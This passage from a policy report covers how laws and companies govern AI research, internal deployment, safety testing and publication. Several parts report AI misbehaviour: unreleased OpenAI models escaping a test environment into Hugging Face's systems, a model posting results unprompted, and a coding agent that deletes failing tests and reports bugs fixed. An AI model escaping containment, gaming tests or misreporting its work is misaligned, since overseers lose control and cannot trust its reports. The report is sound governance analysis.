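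Recital 97 also contains what may be the developers' best counterargument, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. Under the recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This would probably exempt a model that summarises staff meetings. A coding agent that writes the company's commercial software, or helps to train its next product, is much harder to fit into this exception. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also suggest that internal use can trigger the duties, since their examples of placing on the market include a model used for internal processes.

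The two research exemptions do not give internal deployment a general exemption either. Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as covering the work before staff start using a system, and Article 2(6) as covering the few internal systems made and used only for science. This reading fits the wording well, but it is one scholar's interpretation, and a regulator or court could decide otherwise.

Bringing an ordinary coding agent under the Act would add few requirements for the system itself, because it is not in any of the high-risk fields. The larger effect would be on a highly capable model inside the agent, whose provider would have to assess systemic risks before internal use began. Companies that signed the Code of Practice would have to test such a model for the ability to automate AI research. A cautious developer with staff in the EU can finish the systemic-risk assessment before any employee gets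 access, which also makes sense for safety reasons.

### The missing guidance and the new deadlines

The European Commission has promised guidelines explaining the AI Act's research exemptions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice about its plans for 2026, calls this a priority, especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices. The Commission did not want to rewrite the exemptions themselves, and *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), its presentation to member state representatives, gives the reasons. The Commission considered the existing text broad enough, thought guidelines could include more practical examples, and wanted the omnibus to leave basic choices such as the Act's scope alone. The final omnibus left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission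 has issued the guidelines, so companies still have to interpret both exemptions themselves.

The omnibus did change several deadlines for finished systems. The most important dates are now these:

- **2 August 2026:** The authorities began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI took effect. The omnibus did not postpone either.
- **December 2026:** Generative systems already on the market before 2 August had four extra months to comply with the rules on marking AI-generated content. A new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, also takes effect this month.
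- **2 December 2027:** The requirements start to apply to high-risk uses in listed fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. The law firm William Fry puts this delay at sixteen months.
- **2 August 2028:** The requirements start to apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, twelve months later than planned.

A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. Product teams therefore need to track design changes for legal reasons as well as for safety. Breaking the general or high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act*.

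Companies should not wait for these dates before deciding whether a system is high-risk. According to Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines require a provider to assess the intended use before it markets the system or puts it into service. The classification depends on that intended use, even if nobody has used the system yet. A company also cannot avoid a high-risk classification by having a person check the results.

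### State laws in the US

Three US states have passed laws on the most advanced models, and all three laws explicitly address internal use. The fullest comparison is in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. California's SB 53 was the only one of the three in effect in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 includes audit requirements that start in January 2028.

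| Law | Internal use | Reports and checks | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use | The largest developers report these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | In effect |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Nearly the same wording as SB 53 | The Department of Financial Services can issue more detailed rules | 2027 |
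| SB 315 (Illinois) | Also addresses internal use | Outside auditors check whether companies follow their own safety plans | Audits from January 2028 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate before they "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company that gives outside testers access to a model has therefore not deployed it. A company whose own employees use the model has not deployed it either, even if there are thousands of them, but it must still review its safeguards before using the model extensively. The law does not make clear how much use is "extensive", so a developer should set its own figure before staff start using a model widely.

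California's law is clearer than the AI Act about whether internal use counts, but it requires less of the developer. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing in these laws requires safety practices to meet a minimum standard. A developer must publish its approach to internal risks but can decide what the document contains. The Illinois audits will have the same limitation, because auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan without judging the plan's quality.

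Outsiders cannot assess California's regular reports either. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but the legislature dropped that requirement after companies opposed it. The reports go privately to the Office of Emergency Services, where a single AI science adviser reviews them. If the adviser finds something alarming, the office can alert the attorney general, but according to Transformer even the governor has no power to force the company to act.

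The threshold for reporting incidents is also high. Transformer notes that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the July 2026 incident in which its unreleased models broke into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Complying with the state laws is weak evidence that a model is safe, but the laws are still useful to a reviewer. They require a developer to put its approach to internal risk in writing, and a reviewer can then check whether the developer followed it.

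### Federal access before release

The federal government focuses on the weeks before a model's public release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

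A developer preparing a release in the US should therefore allow time for government access, even though the framework is formally voluntary. The developer will have difficulty finding out what the government expects. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A 30-day window also does little about internal deployment, since employees may have been using the model for months before the window opens.

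### China's separate rules for services and research

China regulates public services and research under different rules. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A company could give a new model to its entire staff without coming under these measures. In the EU, doing so might count as putting a system into service.

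Research comes under the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review*, trial rules that took effect in December 2023. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee. Outside experts must also carry out a second review of certain projects, including the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. These duties depend on the subject of the research, so they can apply long before anyone plans a product. They are also narrower than a general safety review, because a large training run with no sensitive subject could fall outside them.

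### Legal duties by stage

The table shows the law as of December 2026. "State laws" means the three US state laws, which apply only to developers of the most advanced models.

| Stage | EU AI Act | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training before any use | Exempt under Article 2(8), though other EU law applies | State laws concentrate on later stages | Ethics review for sensitive subjects |
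| Finished system made and used only for science | Exempt under Article 2(6) | State rules on internal use can apply | Ethics review for sensitive subjects |
| Testing in real-world conditions | Not exempt; high-risk systems need approval, consent and oversight | Access mainly for evaluation is not deployment under SB 53 | 2023 measures apply if the test is a service to the public |
| Internal deployment | Arguably covered if staff or users of the output are in the EU | SB 53 requires a published approach to the risks, a review of safeguards and regular reports | 2023 measures do not apply |
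| Limited release to partners | Generally covered, even if free | Deployment under SB 53, unless mainly for development or evaluation | 2023 measures do not apply if the public has no access |
| Public release | Covered; high-risk requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Review of safeguards under SB 53; voluntary federal access up to 30 days earlier | 2023 measures apply |

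## Who is responsible for safety testing

AI laws place duties on companies and mostly let each company choose which of its teams tests a model and when. People in the field disagree about who should test models and when, partly because they disagree about where the danger comes from. If safety depends on the application, whoever builds and runs the product should be responsible for it, but if a model can do harm before any product exists, its developer has to test it much earlier.

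### Whether the danger is in the model or its use

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues for judging the safety of AI applications rather than the technology itself. Ng makes this argument in the letter that opens *OpenAI Does Deep Research, Google Goes to War, Alibaba Answers DeepSeek*, an issue of the newsletter The Batch from the week of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Ng compares AI with a laptop, which is neither safe nor unsafe until somebody uses it. The harms Ng wants to stop, such as sexual deepfakes, misinformation, unsafe medical diagnoses and addictive apps, all come from particular uses. The letter is mainly about why Ng prefers the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety", and it does not assign tests to anyone. But by Ng's reasoning, the people who build applications are mostly responsible for safety.

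METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, had taken nearly the opposite position a month earlier. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), testing at release suits cars and toys because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful model can also harm people who never use it. Thieves could steal its parameters, employees could misuse it in secret, and the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. METR adds that training is harder to undo than release, because a company can withdraw a service, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the company keeps the parameters. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast those abilities before training.

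The two positions overlap. METR accepts that testing before release is still necessary, and Ng accepts that some things are unsafe because of how they are built, such as an aeroplane that is likely to crash even with a skilled pilot. METR and Ng disagree about whether an advanced model is more like that aeroplane or like a laptop, whose safety depends on how it is used.

The July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's database is strong evidence for the aeroplane comparison, because there was no product and no outside company had built an application. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. A defender of Ng's view could fairly reply that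 running a test is also a use, and that OpenAI was responsible for it. But the developer would then have to assess the model before running it, which is METR's conclusion.

Ng's approach is still the better guide for most everyday harms, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know how a particular hospital will word its questions or who will check the answers.

| Harm | Who is best placed to prevent it | Reason |
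|---|---|---|
| A hospital chatbot gives a wrong diagnosis | Application builder and hospital | They know the patients, the staff and what happens to each answer |
| An app keeps teenagers hooked | Application builder | The harm comes from the app's design |
| Thieves copy an unreleased model | Developer | Only the developer controls the storage |
| A model attacks outside systems during training | Developer | There is no application builder yet |
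| A customer uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack | Both | The developer can measure the ability, and the service operator can watch for misuse |
| A coding agent deletes a customer's data | Both | The model chooses the command, but the builder gave it the permissions |

### Who decides inside the large developers

A company's safety committee may have no power to stop anything, so a reviewer should ask who gathers the evidence, who advises, who decides and who can halt the work.

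OpenAI has published the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs special protection, a Safeguards Report describes the measures and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, examines the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

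The advisers therefore have no veto. But they do decide whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, and a model it doesn't cover might get no such review. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and report suspected violations.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. This makes the review happen earlier, as METR wanted. However, OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group may not see all of them.

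OpenAI has also separated the power to stop research from the research teams. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a "Control Room" that can cut off further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the computing infrastructure, so it works even if a team has not built its own off switch. A reviewer should still ask who may give the order and whether that person is available at all hours.

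Legal responsibility is a separate matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, so they need the test evidence even if the tests took place in California.

According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, while applications go through other launch reviews and central checks by risk experts. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements these forums. For earlier work, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles and advises the teams. This structure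 accommodates both Ng's concerns and METR's. But in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

In the policies they published in 2025, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also left the decision to senior people. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether the safeguards were adequate. At Meta, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risk, with other specialists where necessary, and then a leadership team approved the model or asked for more work. Microsoft's staff sent their assessment and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance, who could delegate the decision. Companies revise these policies often, so a reviewer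 should ask for the version in force on the day of the decision.

In most of these arrangements, the person who accepts the risk also wants the launch to succeed. Their decision may still be right, but this makes the written reasons more important. OpenAI's governance framework requires a justification for accepting systemic risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop being valid. If the record contains only a signature, nobody can later tell whether those conditions have arisen.

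### Separate and merged research and product groups

Meta has tried both separating research from product work and bringing them together. It founded FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, in 2013 and set up a separate group for generative AI products in 2023. In May 2025, CNBC reported that the product group had gained priority at FAIR's expense. Within weeks, Meta combined FAIR, its product teams and a new laboratory for advanced models into one organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

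When research and product groups are separate, researchers can study a fault and publish their findings without delaying a launch, but the people who know the fault best have no say over the product. If the company moves money and computing power towards products, the research group may also lose the staff who could have tested those products.

In a merged group, the same engineers can follow a model from training to launch, so less knowledge gets lost. But one manager may then control both the launch date and the time available for testing. Meta's reorganisation shows how quickly a company's priorities can change, but nobody has compared the results to find out which structure produces safer models.

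A reviewer should therefore look for problems in the handover between separate groups, and in a merged group should check whether a tester can object without going through the manager in charge of the launch.

Reorganisations can also make it unclear who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the team that assessed catastrophic risks at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that it remained. An outsider cannot settle this from a department's name, so the reviewer needs to know who now runs the tests and who receives the results.

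### Reviewers inside and outside the team

Reviewers inside the research team know which data went into a training run and which checkpoint behaved oddly. They are there during training, when an outsider might not know the model exists.

Internal reviewers tend to share the team's assumptions. OpenAI left its escaped model unmonitored because it relied on its own wrong estimate of the model's abilities. An independent reviewer might have made the same mistake, but would have had less reason to accept the estimate without evidence.

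Independent assessors can do little without access to a developer's models and data. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and quotes the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. They can examine unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

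The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is valuable because readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

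Critics think the access is too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what the assessments have missed. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

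It is probably best for insiders to gather most of the evidence and for someone who does not report to the project's manager to judge it. In a light review, this person could be a researcher from another team. A full review of a highly capable model needs people from outside the company who have enough access to check the insiders' most important claims themselves.

### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to use both kinds of reviewer. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the accord's starting point: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology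 safely".

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers that the companies agreed to:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
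- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
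| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum company standards for the controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

By including training, the accord adopts METR's view that responsibility begins before release. Its weakness is enforcement. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Stan notes that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. These audits, like those in Illinois, would mainly check whether a company follows its own plans.

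AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. One of the critics it quotes, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. The accord also leaves out much of the industry. Microsoft's chief executive, for example, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

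### How responsibility gets lost between teams

Even a company with all four layers can release something that nobody has tested. Suppose the research team behind the coding agent finishes a checkpoint in March. The team measures how well the model repairs bugs and whether it can break into computers. The team has no customer databases, so it assumes the product team will test the agent with real tools.

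In April, the researchers produce a better checkpoint with more reinforcement learning and give it to the product team with the March results attached. The product team sees several pages of results, assumes the model has passed, and tests only the login page, the billing and the speed. Both teams do their own work carefully, but customers get a checkpoint and permissions that nobody has tested for safety.

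A short handover record can prevent this. The sending team should complete it whenever a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to a product. The entries below are for the invented coding agent.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Repairing bugs in the company's own code, with a person approving each change |
| Tests done, and on which checkpoint | March checkpoint: bug repair and hacking. April checkpoint: bug repair only |
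| Known failures | Sometimes deletes a failing test and reports the bug as fixed |
| Untested conditions | Live databases, internet access, tasks longer than an hour, hacking ability of the April checkpoint |
| Named owner | The research lead, until the product lead signs |

Teams are most likely to leave the fourth entry blank, but it is the most useful one to the people who receive the model. The receiving team should treat a blank as meaning that nobody has thought about the question, and send the record back. If the team accepts the record, it has to test or block each untested condition that its product will meet. For example, it could keep the agent away from live databases until somebody has tested the agent on a copy.

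One person should be responsible for safety testing, because two teams can each believe that the other is responsible. The research lead stays responsible until the product lead signs to take over, so that someone always is. That person also needs the authority to stop the work, or they could be blamed for problems they had no power to prevent.

OpenAI's two reports come close to such a record. A Safeguards Report must match each way severe harm could happen to the measures against it, and state the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the information. But the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that wipes one customer's database would do far less harm than that, so the product team also needs a record for ordinary failures. OpenAI also doesn't include a named owner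 in its list of what the report must contain.

OpenAI now wants documentation to start earlier. Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Researchers who record known failures during training will not have to reconstruct them from memory at the handover.

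### Companies that build on another firm's model

Many companies that sell AI products did not train the underlying model. For example, a software firm might rent a model from a large developer, use it to build a patient helpline and sell the helpline to a hospital. The developer has tested the model but has never seen the helpline. The software firm cannot inspect the model's training data or earlier checkpoints, although it knows the helpline. The hospital knows its patients and may assume that the other two have tested everything.

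Ng's approach works well here, because only the software firm and the hospital can test the helpline with realistic questions from patients. The firm can treat the developer's system card, the published report on the model's tests and safeguards, as an incoming handover record. The card may describe a different version of the model, or tests in English when the patients speak Turkish. Anything the card does not cover belongs under untested conditions. The firm should then write its own record for the hospital, including the failures it found.

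The developer remains responsible for what its customers cannot check, such as the security of the parameters and the model's most dangerous abilities. Its responsibility also grows when it gives customers more control. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, letting customers train a model further or releasing its parameters can make the earlier reports out of date. Once the parameters are public, the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, and anyone who downloads it can try to remove its safeguards.

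The most common problems come from updates. If the developer replaces the rented model with a newer one, the software firm has tested a model its customers no longer use. The contract should let the firm keep the old version until it has repeated its tests on the new one. It should also name a person at each company who must report new failures to the others. The hospital also needs a way to switch off the helpline without waiting for either supplier to agree.

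## Reviewing small experiments and the publication of results

Most fundamental research on algorithms needs very little safety review. If the answers to the four questions about purpose, scale, containment and outputs all justify a light review, the reviewer then only needs to check whether the experiment could do harm, whether the finding could do harm once people know it, and whether somebody could reuse what the experiment leaves behind.

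An experiment's danger comes from its data, tools and network access, and from the model's abilities. A tiny model trained on medical records can leak them even if it can do nothing else. A capable model is dangerous mainly because of what it can access. Rogoff recounts in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* how the models in OpenAI's July 2026 test got from a closed test environment into another company's systems.

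An experiment that is safe to run can still produce results that people could misuse. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The work endangered nobody in the laboratory, but the researchers realised that the same tool could help someone design poisons.

People can also use artefacts such as datasets and checkpoints in ways nobody has reviewed, which is especially risky with a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave.

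### A one-page form

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has examined AI grant proposals since 2020, and its experience is useful to anyone designing a review form. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that researchers initially named risks and then argued that they were unlikely, so the organisers began asking how the project's design addressed each risk. Researchers also wanted specific questions, and one engineer complained that the prompt amounted to asking "what do you think is wrong?"

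The form below applies both lessons. The first experiment trains the puzzle-solver with partial credit. The second uses the same training code on a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) that can write and run programs.

| Entry | Puzzle-solver without tools | Frontier model that runs programs |
|---|---|---|
| Research question, and what would end the work | Does partial credit speed up learning? Ends after 20 short runs | Does the effect hold for large models? Ends after one run of fixed length |
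| Model, and the closest one already tested | Tiny; far weaker than any tested model | The company's best model; its abilities after this training are unknown |
| Data | Computer-generated puzzles | Public code, which may contain real passwords |
| Tools, network and permissions | None | Runs programs; downloads software through a filter |
| What could others do with the finding that they cannot do now? | Train puzzle-solvers faster | Perhaps train any coding or hacking model faster |
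| What will remain, where, and until when? | Small checkpoints in the team's folder for a year | Checkpoints that may be more capable than the company's products |
| What has the team done about each risk? | No tools or sensitive data to protect | Isolated machines and logging, neither yet tested |
| Publication plan | Paper and code | Undecided |
| **Decision** | No further review | Full review before the run starts |

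The puzzle-solver needs no further review because it meets all these conditions. The model is no more capable than ones the organisation has tested, and it has no tools, outside network access or real passwords. The data are neither personal nor hazardous. Neither the team nor a colleague outside it can name a plausible harmful use of the finding. The artefacts have an owner, a restricted location and a deletion date. The colleague signs the form, and the team can start the same day.

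Any one of these triggers sends a project to a fuller review:

- The model may become more capable than any the organisation has tested, or the training could improve a dangerous ability such as hacking.
- The model can run programs, reach a network or use real passwords.
- The team has removed the model's usual safeguards.
- The data contain private information or instructions for causing serious harm.
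- The finding could weaken a security measure or safeguard that people rely on.
- Somebody outside the team wants a checkpoint, dataset or piece of code.
- The experiment produces an ability or behaviour that the team did not expect.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for research that AI systems carry out themselves. Under this rule, a person should explicitly authorise, in a logged decision, any physical experiment that an AI initiates, any irreversible intervention and any release of an agent that can modify itself.

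The second experiment meets at least two of the triggers, even though the team has not changed its training code. This is easy to miss because the team can truthfully describe the run as a repeat of approved work. But partial credit may affect a capable model in ways that it could not affect a puzzle-solver. For example, if the software gives points for each test that a program passes, the model may learn to alter the tests. The safety of the small experiment is therefore almost no evidence that the large one is safe.

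### Why university ethics boards miss these risks

American universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), which approve research on people before it begins. The boards exist to protect participants and grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Under the usual interpretation of the federal rules, research on an algorithm is not research on human subjects, so many boards decline to review it.

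Even if the boards accepted it, they could not do much more. Bernstein and colleagues point out that under federal policy an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that IRBs have no authority over harm to people outside the study or over what others do with published findings. Neither partial-credit experiment would normally need IRB approval. If the team paid people to rate the model's answers, a board might check their consent and pay, but would have no reason to ask whether the model could break out of its test environment.

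Several organisations have set up other bodies to fill this gap. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) lists Microsoft Research's programme (2013), Google DeepMind's committee (2019) and the Stanford review (2020).

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford made its review a condition of receiving certain AI grants. Applicants submit a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how the design reduces them. The funder first selects proposals on merit. At least two panel members then read each selected proposal, usually one from the project's field and one with a different perspective, and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel clears the less worrying proposals with written comments and asks the other teams to respond. The funder releases money only after the review is complete, but it keeps the final decision.

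In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked 16 teams to respond, including all six applicants for large grants. It eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, panel members raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Some teams changed their plans. One group building AI tutors committed to designing them for use with a teacher in the room. An engineering group considered making privacy its main research question.

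Bernstein and colleagues found that 58% of the researchers who answered a survey thought the process had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers were judging themselves and the study had no comparison group. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a specific change. Some commitments were also modest. A team developing a sensor for stress at work promised to explain its privacy protections in its papers, which would not stop an employer from building a version without them.

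By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding. According to Stanford HAI, deliberate misuse was a concern in 61% of projects. The toxicity team first proposed to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor its users. The panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted policymakers, industry and other scientists but found the existing guidance inadequate. The ESR then began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The ESR is still running, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a one-page ESR statement even for grants of $75,000 or less.

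An AI company could copy the timing of this review more easily than its content. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar condition to new staff positions, and attaching it to computing power would work at least as well. But none of the 14 themes they found in the first year's reviews was about containing a capable model, so a company would need to add technical triggers like the ones above.

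### Conference review after the work is done

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, good and bad, and let technical reviewers refer papers to ethics experts. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) describes how the organisers then replaced the compulsory section with a checklist.

The ethics review continued, but reviewers disagreed about which papers needed it. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. In an experiment, two independent committees assessed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only three in common. The organisers accepted eight papers on condition that the researchers made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

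NeurIPS (2023) later reported 502 flagged papers, or 3.8% of submissions. The current rules keep the same basic arrangement. NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but not a separate impact section. Its ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but not reject it, though the programme chairs can do so in extreme cases.

Review at this stage comes too late to change most research. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that reviewers at another major conference, ICLR, had flagged and that researchers resubmitted elsewhere after rejection or withdrawal. The researchers made no visible change in response to the concern in 217 papers, and mainly changed how they discussed it in 153. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 papers (17%). Researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then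 dropped those concessions after rejection.

The study leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. Its 17% is also not directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, because the first figure comes from reading papers and the second from asking researchers. Even so, both studies support early review. One Stanford researcher said the panel's comments could have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

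### Keeping the burden low

Many researchers object that safety review will slow down work that could never hurt anyone, and conference organisers have some evidence for this. ACL Rolling Review warns in its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that flagging too many papers overloads reviewers and may hold back valuable research. At NeurIPS 2021, when two ethics reviewers examined the same paper, both found no ethical issue about 35% of the time.

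Tiered review can answer much of this objection. Biology has a precedent. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the US government prohibits federal support for a defined class of dangerous experiments on pathogens and applies risk-based oversight to other life-sciences research. Stanford's panel cleared 25 of its first 41 proposals without asking for a response. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the process again, though 37% of those not asked for a response would do so only if required.

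But tiers save time only if people sort projects correctly, and the two NeurIPS committees could hardly agree on which papers to flag. The triggers for small experiments should therefore be facts that a colleague can check, such as whether the model can reach a network, rather than impressions of whether the work is worrying. The organisation can also reread a random sample of the forms each quarter, and shorten the form if none of the sampled projects should have gone to a fuller review.

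### Deciding whether to publish

A company should decide whether to publish a result separately from whether to run the experiment because, unlike an experiment, a method can't be withdrawn once others have copied it. The team should decide about publication after it has the results, since it may not know beforehand what it will find. It also has to prevent the model from posting results before then, as an OpenAI model has already posted an algorithmic result publicly.

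There is a strong case for publishing most fundamental research openly, because other scientists can then find mistakes, repeat the experiment and use the result to make their own systems safer. AI safety research already has too little independent checking and sharing of results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers in a pilot study and found that none cited an independent test of its central claim. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies increasingly keep findings internal, which leaves each company to develop safeguards by itself.

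The case for delaying publication depends on whether the extra time lets somebody prevent harm. Anthropic faced this decision in November 2026, after its unreleased models found a new attack on lattice-based encryption, a method designed to withstand quantum computers. Researchers who reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack was completely impractical (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic tested whether anyone could extend the attack to systems in use, showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, and published the paper on 30 November.

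OpenAI and Anthropic made the opposite choice about a separate set of weaknesses, which affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. The delay gives organisations time to adopt newer standards that don't have these weaknesses. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

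Even brief secrecy can do harm. CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic on AI and encryption* reports that an Anthropic employee shared the lattice paper in a workshop's Slack channel on 15 November and asked members to pass it only to close collaborators. Rumours spread that Anthropic could break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption system, and corporate security teams had few facts to reassure their boards. Thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a critic who blamed the weeks of secrecy for needless panic. A team that delays a paper should therefore have a short statement ready, listing the systems the finding does not affect.

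Researchers can often publish part of their work. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) measures how easily people can manipulate the sources that AI search tools cite. The researchers published their measurements, which help defenders decide what to fix, but withheld the templates for producing manipulative content. They reasoned that manipulators could already buy this know-how but defenders didn't have the measurements.

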